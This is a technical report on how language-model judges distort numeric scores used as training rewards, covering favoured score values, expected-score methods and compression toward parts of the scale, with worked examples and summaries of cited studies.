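# Anchoring and scale-use biases in numeric rewards from language-model judges

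## How a language model's score becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to evaluate a piece of work, often with a numeric score. Developers use these scores to compare systems, filter text and train other models. In training, the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Ideally the score would depend only on the quality of the work, but two biases also affect it. Scale-use bias is a tendency to give some scores far more often than others, or to leave part of the scale unused. Anchoring is a tendency for the score to move toward a number already in the prompt. A model trained on distorted rewards may learn the wrong thing or learn very little, depending on the kind of distortion.

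### From a research summary to 0.8

Suppose a company is training an agent, a language model that can search the web and act over several steps, to write better research summaries. The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a task, such as summarising the evidence on night shifts and heart disease, then runs some searches, opens a dozen papers and writes 600 words. That complete attempt, including the searches, is one rollout.

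A program then pastes the task, the summary and a rubric into a prompt for the judge. The rubric lists the criteria, for instance that the summary should cover the largest studies and separate correlation from cause. The judge prints "8" on a scale from 0 to 10. The training code extracts the 8 from the reply, divides it by ten and records a reward of 0.8. The code then adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that the choices in highly scored rollouts become slightly more likely.

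Whether 0.8 counts as high depends on the other rollouts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each medical or scientific question, had GPT-4o-mini rate them, and trained the policy with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average for its group. Under such an algorithm, a reward of 0.8 makes a response more likely if the group averages 0.6, but less likely if it averages 0.9. The training code passes on only the number, even if the judge also wrote that the summary missed an important trial.

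A pointwise score is one the judge gives to a single output without comparing it with others, such as an 8 for one summary. Systems differ in the scale they use and in how they turn the score into a reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains an agent to write research reports, has its judge score one criterion at a time with a whole number from 0 to 4, which the code divides by 4. Dividing by a constant such as 4 or 10 changes only the units, so if the judge never gives a 1, the reward 0.25 never occurs. In *Long-MDR* (2026), the judge compares an agent's final answer with a reference answer and gives any value between 0 and 1. The code then adds a bonus for finishing, subtracts penalties for behaviour such as giving up after very few tool calls, and sets the whole reward to zero if the agent made more than one tool call in any round.

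### Why use a number at all

Many tasks don't need a judge because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes two common rules for scoring research agents this way: exact match, which checks whether the answer is identical to a reference string, and the F1 score, which measures how much the words of the two overlap. Neither rule is much use for a 600-word summary, which can be correct in many different wordings. *Thomson* (2026) uses programs to check things like citation format and tool use, and uses judges only for open-ended qualities that no program can verify.

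A judge could still answer yes or no. In the common arrangement that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, take as their reference setting, the judge gives a true-or-false verdict on each criterion $c_k$ in the rubric, and the code combines the verdicts using a weight $w_k$ for each criterion:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,[\text{criterion } k \text{ is met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

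The bracket equals 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and the summary meets those with weights 5 and 2, its reward is 7/10. Yes-or-no verdicts can therefore add up to a fractional reward, but a single verdict, unlike a rating from 0 to 10, can't distinguish a summary that barely fails a criterion from one that doesn't address it at all. *Long-MDR* gives the same reason for using a continuous scale, since answers to its research questions are often lists or descriptions that an agent gets partly right.

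A drawback of finer scales is that evaluators disagree more about the middle values. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about criteria in the category "partially satisfied", and it adopted a stricter mapping from verdicts to rewards. A finer scale lets the judge express small differences in quality, but it doesn't ensure that differences in the scores reflect real ones.

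The other alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. This avoids numeric scales and judges' habits in using them. However, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that the order of the two candidates affected the choice, especially with smaller judges, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Comparing every pair also takes many more judge calls. Sixteen rollouts need 16 pointwise scores, but they form 120 pairs, which take 240 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Developers can compare fewer pairs or, as Lee and colleagues did in their main experiments, train a separate reward model on a set of comparisons. That model scores new outputs with little compute, but it becomes outdated as the policy changes because it learned from the early policy's outputs.

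To avoid staleness, Lee and colleagues also had an off-the-shelf language model rate each output directly, from 1 to 10, during training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from comparisons by a judge of the same size. This is good evidence that numeric scores can train a policy, but the models were small and the outputs were short summaries, which give a judge much less to weigh than a long agent rollout.

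The rubric matters as well as the scale. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with a judge that gave 1–10 ratings without criteria, and another with a judge that saw a rubric written for each question. On a set of 1,000 health conversations, the first policy scored 23.9% and the second 35.9%. Both judges gave whole numbers on the same scale, so the scale can't explain the difference.

### The printed number is one outcome among several

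A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a number. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the judge in the example reaches its score, it might give "7" a probability of 0.25, "8" a probability of 0.55 and "9" a probability of 0.20. The software printed 8 either by drawing a token at random from this probability distribution or by taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

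The average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability, is the expected score:

$$s = \sum_i i \, P(i)$$

The expected score here is 7.95. For another summary, the judge might give "7", "8" and "9" probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, for an expected score of 7.60. At temperature zero, both summaries receive an 8, so the difference between them is lost. If the software samples the score instead, the summary with the lower expected score will get the higher score about one time in six.

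Lee and colleagues used the expected score as their reward, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scores companies' climate disclosures, also switched to expected scores because a single sampled rating was noisy, and found that they separated the "A-List" companies from the rest more clearly overall. Calculating an expected score requires the token probabilities, which providers don't always give. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, couldn't get these for OpenAI's best models, so they approximated the expected score by averaging ten answers sampled at temperature 1.

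When the judge writes a critique before its score, the probabilities of the possible scores depend on that particular critique. Another run could produce a harsher critique and a different distribution, so even the full set of probabilities from one run does not capture all the variation in the judge's scores.

### Anchoring and rating habits in people

The word "anchoring" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true value was higher or lower, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from the wheel's number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a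 65. Participants could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the number in view and adjust too little. The starting point can also be a number people calculate themselves. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product, and the median answer was 2,250 for 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

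An anchor in a judge's prompt may be an earlier score for the same work or an example that shows the judge how to format its reply. For instance, the rubric prompt of Gunjal and colleagues includes a sample answer with a rating of 7.

People also have habits in how they use rating scales. In *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022) showed participants a picture of dots for five seconds and asked them to estimate the number of dots, between 0 and 1,000. A second experiment used general knowledge questions. Participants who wrote a number gave a round one, such as a multiple of 100 in the dots task, on about half of the questions. Those who marked a position on a line rarely chose a round number. A language-model judge always writes its score as a number, the format that produced the rounding in people.

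Rounding may not be simple carelessness. Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, analysed more than 4,500 ratings that people gave their own health. Scores ending in zero became less common further from 50, particularly toward 100. If people were just rounding to the nearest ten, how often they did so should not depend on the position on the scale.

Raters are also known to avoid extremes. *Zero party data between hype and hope* notes that survey respondents tick "agree" more readily than "strongly agree", which psychologists call central tendency bias. This bias is far from universal. When participants in *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* rated how fluid or flexible a moving material looked, their answers clustered at both ends of the scale. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites earlier survey research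 in which 25–30% of respondents favoured the extreme categories and 11–33% favoured the middle one.

Language-model judges show some patterns that resemble human biases, and researchers have borrowed the names. Similar behaviour does not show a shared cause, so Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, write of "functional analogs" of human biases. The cause could easily differ for round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* reports that roundness influences how often a number appears in English, so a model could learn to prefer 90 over 91 from its training text, without anything like a person's uncertainty about an estimate. Stureborg and colleagues treat the origin of the preference as an open question. A remedy that works on people may therefore fail on judges, and only a test on judges can show whether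 it works.

### Shift, compression, clustering and noise

This report distinguishes four kinds of error in a judge's scores. A shift moves scores up or down together. Compression shrinks the gaps between the scores of good and bad work. Clustering occurs when different pieces of work get the same favoured score. Noise is variation between repeated scores for the same work under the same prompt. The examples below use a scale from 0 to 100.

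| Distortion | Score the work deserves | Score the judge prints |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 40, 60, 80 | 30, 50, 70 |
| Compression | 40, 60, 80 | 60, 70, 80 |
| Clustering | 83, 86, 88 | 85, 85, 85 |
| Noise | 80, judged three times | 74, 80, 85 |

Experimenters detect a shift in scores by keeping the work the same and changing the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored the same texts 0.41 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the prompt presented them as revisions with a low earlier score. This average does not show whether every score moved equally.

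Judge scores are noisy, so running the same prompt twice can produce different scores. Stureborg and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when ratings agree perfectly. Repeated ratings by GPT-4 agreed less (0.587) than ratings of the same summaries by different human experts (0.659). GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Long-MDR* still reports slight variation between repeated judgments.

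Counting how often a judge gives each score can reveal clustering. A spike at 85 with almost nothing at 84 or 86 is hard to attribute to the quality of the outputs. Compression is harder to establish, because a narrow range of scores may mean only that the outputs were about equally good. To tell the difference, a researcher needs an outside measure of quality, such as expert ratings or copies of a text with deliberate errors.

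The distortions can also occur together. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, instructs its judge to spread scores more evenly and avoid "clusters at the high end", which addresses both an unused lower range and scores concentrated on a few values. The distortions are even harder to separate during training. If two rollouts receive 0.7 and 0.8, the gap may reflect a better summary or just a different draw from the judge's distribution. *Thomson* points out that the spread of rewards within a group mixes differences in quality with this random variation.

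## Favoured values and the information lost in a single number

Language-model judges asked to score from 1 to 100 have used only a few of those values often, so their rewards are less fine-grained than the scale allows. Outputs of somewhat different quality receive the same favoured value, and the reward no longer shows which was better. The probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores retain some of this difference, so a developer who can read them can recover part of it.

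### Which scores judges favour

In an early study, Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. The judges gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92, with further peaks at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and almost none fell between 1 and 60.

The lower range may be empty partly because the summaries were good. Human experts gave most of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article, one of the four qualities in the dataset. But quality can't explain the dip at 92. Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic grading also leaves much of the range below 60 unused, so the judges may have learned this convention from their training text. They also connect the peaks to an earlier finding that language models favour certain option labels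 when answering multiple-choice questions.

In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a language model mark 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The model favoured multiples of 5, and its most common mark was 65. The evidence is weaker here because the paper gives a graph without counts, doesn't name the model and has no human marks for comparison. Still, a peak at 65 is far from peaks at 90 and 95. Favoured values seem to depend on the judge, the task or both, so a developer can't assume that a correction for one judge will suit another.

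For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the evidence is indirect. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had it score pairs of responses to the same prompt on a 9-point scale and a 99-point scale. The most probable score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs on the 9-point scale and in 20% on the 99-point scale, even though the 99-point scale has eleven times as many scores.

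The judge often gave two responses the same most probable score even though its probabilities for them differed. When the researchers instead calculated each response's expected score on the 99-point scale and rounded it to a whole number, only 3% of pairs tied, so equal quality is unlikely to explain most of the original ties. As a rough guide, a judge that spread its scores evenly over just five values would tie 20% of the time if the scores of two responses were unrelated. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a scale with 99 values.

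It is less clear whether the newest judges have the same habit. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested judges as recent as Qwen3.5-9B in *JudgeMoE*, but they report how well the scores agree with human ratings, not how often the judges gave each score. *ADRA-Bank*'s instruction to avoid clusters at the high end suggests that its developers still expected the problem in 2025. The habit is therefore well documented for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and likely for GPT-4o. For later judges, a developer would have to count how often each score appears, which takes only a few hundred scores from the judge and task in question.

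### Why different distributions print the same score

Suppose a judge rates two research summaries from 1 to 5. For the first summary, it gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.45. For the second, it gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.45. At temperature zero, both summaries receive a 4. The expected scores are different:

$$0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times 5 = 4.45$$

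$$0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times 3 = 3.55$$

The first summary nearly got a 5 and the second nearly got a 3. The printed score removes this difference of 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove a general version of this. Let the most probable score be $s_m$, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and let another score $s_a$ have the remaining probability $\varepsilon$, which is less than 0.5. The printed score is $s_m$ for every such value of $\varepsilon$. The expected score is

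$$s = s_m + \varepsilon\,(s_a - s_m)$$

and it moves whenever $\varepsilon$ does. If 4 is the most probable score and 5 is the alternative, for instance, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the expected score from 4.1 to 4.4, while the printed score stays at 4.

Real judges produce distributions like these. In an example from *TrustJudge*, a judge rated a reply to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. It assigned a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4, for an expected score of 3.38. The printed score would be 3, the same as for a reply where the judge assigned a probability of 1 to a score of 3.

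Printed scores can also put two outputs in the wrong order. For a third research summary, the judge might give "5", "4" and "3" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. This summary receives a 5, while the first received a 4, but its expected score is 4.15, lower than the first summary's 4.45. Training on the printed scores would teach the policy to prefer the summary that the judge rated lower on average.

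The expected score isn't automatically the right number to report, and *JudgeMoE* sets out when it is. Let $Y$ be the score a human would give, $P$ the judge's distribution, $m$ the average human score for outputs with that distribution, and $a$ the number that the software reports. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2 \mid P] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P) + (m-a)^2$$

The first term comes from variation in the human scores, which the software can't change. Reporting $m$ reduces the second term to zero. If the judge is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often humans give each score, $m$ equals the expected score. To match the human's whole-number score exactly as often as possible, the most probable score is the better choice. Squared error is the more relevant measure for a reward, because a reward depends on the sizes of the differences between outputs,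 but the argument still requires calibrated probabilities. Liu and colleagues checked the calibration of final scores against human ratings but did not establish it for the token probabilities.

An average also loses information. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 has an expected score of 2, and so does a judge that is certain of a 2. The first judge's output may be excellent or terrible, while the second's is probably mediocre. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried to separate such cases with a "risk-averse" score, which subtracts the lower semi-deviation from the expected score. The lower semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with scores above the mean contributing zero. For the evenly split judge it is about 0.71, so the risk-averse score is 1.29, while the certain judge's score remains 2. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying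 preferred responses only from 88.0% to 88.4%, so most of the useful information was already in the expected score.

### Tests of the expected score

Language-model judging has used expected scores since G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text. Later researchers tested whether expected scores improve on printed ones.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the expected score with the most probable score for GPT-4o and three smaller judges. They used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred response and a worse one, and 1,132 comparisons from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. A method earned one point for scoring the preferred response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Some of these cases used pointwise scoring, and others showed the judge both responses at once.

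Pointwise scoring showed clear gains when the judges gave a score without reasoning first:

| Judge | Benchmark | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Almost all of the expected score's gain over the most probable score on RewardBench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs, each counted as half correct. In those pairs, the expected score picked the preferred response 72% of the time. Moving from 50% to 72% on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual improvement of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 6.7 points, against an actual 7.1. Where the most probable scores did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

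*TrustJudge* tests consistency instead. Each judge scored individual responses and also compared them in pairs, and the researchers counted how often the two conflicted. They conflict if the judge prefers one response in the comparison but gives it an equal or lower score, or if the comparison is a tie but the scores differ. The table gives the share of conflicting pairs for three ways of obtaining the score. *TrustJudge*'s proposed method asks for a score on a finer scale, calculates the expected score and converts it back to the original scale.

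| Judge | Printed score | Expected score, as in G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from using an expected score at all. For Llama-3.1-70B, computing the expected score as in G-Eval accounts for 7.55 of the 8.43 points gained.

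Some of this reduction follows from the definition of a conflict. Two equal scores conflict with any comparison that has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without any knowledge of quality. Fewer conflicts also don't mean that the scores are more accurate. The researchers tested accuracy separately by checking which method came closer to a human-verified reference score. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge came closer than the printed score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, where 50% would mean no advantage.

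Expected scores sometimes increased conflicts. In a smaller test that separated responses by type of task, Qwen2.5-7B's conflicts on writing tasks rose from 20.95% with printed scores to 30.48% with expected scores calculated as in G-Eval. On maths tasks, the average over three judges was slightly worse with expected scores. A developer should test the expected score on the intended task before adopting it.

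*JudgeMoE* tested six newer open judges, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and helpful answers. It measured agreement with humans by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the outputs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Some runs had to be excluded because the correlation was undefined, which happens, for example, when a judge gives every output the same score. In most of the remaining runs, the expected score agreed better with humans than the most probable score did.

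Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the six judges' scores into one. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when it received only the judges' most probable scores, 0.310 with only their expected scores, and 0.367 with both. The expected score therefore does not contain everything useful in the distribution. A natural explanation is that the gap between the two scores carries information about the judge's uncertainty. For instance, if the most probable score is 5 but the expected score is 3.5, the judge gave substantial probability to low scores.

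These studies compare scores with human preferences or with the judge's own comparisons, and a better evaluator need not be a better source of rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on expected scores but, as Wang, Zhang and Choi note, didn't compare these with printed scores. Lee and colleagues' results therefore show that expected scores can work as rewards, but not how much the policy gained from using them instead of printed scores.

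### Where the expected score fails

A single score can take up several tokens. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, store "85" as one token, while others split it into "8" and "5". With split digits, the probability of a score is a product:

$$P(85) = P(8) \times P(5 \mid 8)$$

Suppose the judge gives "8" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit and "9" a probability of 0.4. If the software picks "8", the model calculates second-digit probabilities only for scores that start with 8. If scores in the eighties average 86 and scores in the nineties average 92, the expected score is 88.4, but this run gives only the 86. On a scale from 1 to 10 the problem can be worse, because the best score, 10, starts with the same digit as the worst score, 1.

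The software can get the missing probabilities by running the judge again with each possible first digit already in place. Wang, Zhang and Choi faced a similar problem when their judges scored two responses in one reply, because the second score depended on the first. They did not try every possible first score, because with a commercial model the cost would grow with the number of possible scores. Scales with only single-digit scores, such as their 1-to-9 scale, avoid the problem of split digits.

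The software must also find the score in the judge's reply. If the judge did not follow the required format, Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for the last position where score tokens had a combined probability above 0.5. If there was none, they recorded the minimum score of 1. This default may be acceptable in an evaluation with few failures, but in training it would penalize an output because the software could not find a score in the judge's reply.

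Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not scores, such as a word or a bracket. Suppose 10% does so in the example where the judge's probability was split between 4 and 5. The weighted sum then falls from 4.45 to about 4.0, although the relative probabilities of the two scores have not changed. Dividing by the total probability of the score tokens corrects this. *TrustJudge* describes G-Eval as lacking this step and adds it. However, the formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which would change their relative sizes. Applied literally to the rating of the Hawaii reply, it would lower the expected score from 3.38 to about 3.07, because it gives considerable weight to scores that had almost no probability. Applying the exponential to the logarithms of the probabilities gives the intended result.

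A provider may hide the probabilities or return only some of them. The *TrustJudge* experiments collected the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which covers a 5-point scale but at most a fifth of a 100-point one. Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten samples instead of using probabilities, with mixed results. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging raised agreement with human experts from 0.339 to 0.397, measured by Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree. On a scale from 1 to 10, it lowered agreement from 0.428 to 0.389. The comparison is imperfect because the single scores came from temperature 0 and the averages from temperature 1, but it shows that sampling is not always a good substitute.

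Ten samples are also too few to detect small differences. If the judge gives two summaries only 4s and 5s, with expected scores of 4.45 and 4.35, the averages of ten samples will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time and will tie about one time in six. Sampling also requires more judge calls, so a group of 16 rollouts would take 160 instead of 16.

Writing an explanation before the score causes a different problem, because it tends to narrow the judge's distribution over possible scores and so moves the expected score closer to the printed one. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the distribution's standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, after rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1. On the original nine-point scale, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

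The uncertainty may remain, since another critique could have led to a different score. If half of a judge's critiques end in a near-certain 3 and half in a near-certain 4, the expected score over all critiques is 3.5, but each run gives a value close to 3 or 4. Averaging over several critiques would recover the 3.5 but would require several full judge calls. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

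The researchers found that removing the explanation increased the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, but that of the most probable scores by only 1.4. The smaller judges accounted for most of the gain, since the accuracy of GPT-4o's expected scores rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%. The researchers used a single prompt that asked for a short explanation, so the result is poor evidence about judges trained to reason at length, and it doesn't show that a judge could assess a long agent rollout without working through it first.

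*TrustJudge* includes one such reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its printed scores conflicted with its direct comparisons in 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Using expected scores, as in G-Eval, reduced this only to 53.63%. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge, but they didn't test this, and one small model is weak evidence about reasoning judges in general.

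Finally, an expected score is an average of the judge's own probabilities, so it inherits any bias in them. Suppose two summaries deserve 83 and 87 out of 100, but the judge gives nearly all the probability to favoured values:

| Score deserved | P(80) | P(85) | P(90) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 84.85 |
| 87 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 85.15 |

The expected scores preserve the correct order, while the printed scores are tied at 85. But a 4-point difference has shrunk to 0.3, which a slight change in the prompt could reverse. Similarly, if a judge assigns almost no probability to scores below 70, the expected score of even a terrible output will stay near 70 or above.

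An experiment in *CBEVAL* suggests that round numbers can affect a model's token probabilities. Shaikh and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to choose between two stocks and varied how often one of them made a loss, from 0% to 100% of the time. The probability of choosing that stock should have fallen steadily as its losses became more frequent, but it jumped at multiples of ten. This is not a direct test of scoring, because the round numbers were in the question and the model answered with a letter. However, the irregularity was already present in the token probabilities, so averaging over the possible answers would not remove it.

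## Scores squeezed toward the middle or the top of the scale

A judge can use many different values and still give good and bad work scores that are too close together. These compressed scores gather near the middle, top or bottom of the scale, depending on the judge and the task.

### Compression as a slope

Suppose a researcher has a reference score for each output, usually from human experts. The researcher plots the reference scores on the horizontal axis and the judge's scores on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line. The slope $b$ is how many points the judge's score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the reference score. A slope of 1 means the judge preserves differences in full, while a slope of 0.5 means a 60-point gap between reference scores becomes a 30-point gap between the judge's scores.

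Let $c$ be the reference score at which the line gives the correct value. For work that deserves a score of $q$, the judge's average error is then

$$\bar{s}(q) - q = (1-b)(c-q)$$

If $b$ is below 1, the judge overrates work below $c$ and underrates work above it. The value of $c$ determines which error is more common. The table shows the average scores from three judges, each with a slope of 0.5.

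| Score the work deserves | $c = 50$ | $c = 90$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 65 | 85 | 45 |

The judge with $c = 50$ shows central tendency. The judge with $c = 90$ overrates nearly everything and compresses its scores into the upper half of the scale. The judge with $c = 10$ underrates nearly everything, especially the best work.

Reference scores contain errors too, and these lower the slope even for a judge that doesn't compress. Suppose two equally careful people rate a pile of essays. The essays that one of them rated highest include some that this person happened to overrate, so the other's ratings of those essays will be lower on average. The reverse happens at the bottom. If each reference score is the true quality $q$ plus an independent random error $e$, then

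$$b_{\text{measured}} = b \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, the fraction is 0.5. Each person's ratings will then have a slope of 0.5 against the other's, even though neither person compresses the scale. A fair test therefore compares the judge's slope with a human rater's slope against the same kind of reference, rather than with a slope of 1. Random error in the judge's own scores doesn't lower the slope, because it averages out around the line.

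A low slope can also come from a judge that uses the whole scale but follows quality poorly. The slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations:

$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}}{\sigma_{\text{reference}}}$$

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 has a slope of 0.3 even if its scores are as spread out as the reference scores. A researcher should therefore look at the spread of the scores as well as the slope.

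### Clock drawings at the ends of the scale

The Clock Drawing Test helps doctors screen for cognitive impairment by having a patient draw a clock showing a given time. A clinician rates the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and other general-purpose models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100.

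On a scale from 0 to 5, errors at the ends can only go inward, so any imperfect judge will make some. To see whether language models make more, the researchers compared GPT-5 with a vision transformer, an image-processing network they had trained on human scores of other drawings. GPT-5 moved 34.0% of the drawings toward the centre of the scale, compared with 25.6% for the vision transformer. GPT-5's slope was lower by only 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). The overall difference in compression was therefore small, and most of the inward errors were at the ends of the scale.

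The share of scores within one level of the human score is a common measure of agreement, but it hides this problem. GPT-5 was within one level for 92% of drawings, and the vision transformer for 91%. A judge that scored perfectly from 1 to 4 but gave a 1 to every drawing that deserved a 0 and a 4 to every drawing that deserved a 5 would be within one level every time. Its average error on this benchmark would be 0.33 levels, better than the vision transformer's 0.52, but it could never tell an accurate clock from a reasonably accurate one.

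Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt raised the share of top drawings that GPT-5 scored 5 from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of bottom drawings it scored 0 only from 35% to 41%. Removing the prompt's medical language, in case it made the model cautious about implying a diagnosis, reduced the share of top drawings that GPT-5 scored 5 to 5%. GPT-5's errors also shifted scores toward the middle on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

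GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as evidence that GPT-5 can use the top score, and conclude that it can recognise the best drawings but tends to avoid extreme scores. But a judge like that would still give more 5s to the best drawings than to the next-best. GPT-5 may simply have judged accuracy differently from the human raters. The vision transformer had an advantage here because it was trained on thousands of human scores, while GPT-5 was given only a short description of each level.

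### Learner essays and the missing top levels

Essay scoring allows a direct comparison with human slopes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits. The judges were three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models" (Jev and Decider), which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

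The table gives slopes for the three language models and for Jev's most probable answer. For the human raters, it gives the slope of one rater's scores against the other's.

| Trait | Human raters | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
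| Phraseology | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Grammar | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Conventions | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Slopes ranged from 0.14 to 0.54 for the judges and from 0.44 to 0.54 for the human raters. The comparison favours the judges, even on syntax, where they seem to match the raters. Their reference is the rounded average of two ratings, which contains less random error than the single rating used for the human slope. Over all six traits, the human slope is 0.50. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so a judge that didn't compress would have a slope of about 0.67 (rounding the average lowers this a little). The judges' overall slopes were 0.29 to 0.44.

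The judges also rarely used the top of the scale. The human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their individual ratings, and rounding half-levels up raised the share to 36.3% in the reference scores. Neither Jev nor any of the language models gave a 4 or 5 more than 4.2% of the time. They used the bottom of the scale more freely. Luna gave a 1 in 376 of 1,548 ratings, while the human raters gave it in only 11 of 3,096. The value of $c$ is about two levels below the average reference score for Jev and about 1.4 levels below it for Gemini. Almost every essay was therefore above $c$ and received too low a score, and the largest errors were on the best essays. Jev's average error grew from −1.02 levels for the weakest group of essays to −1.63 for the strongest.

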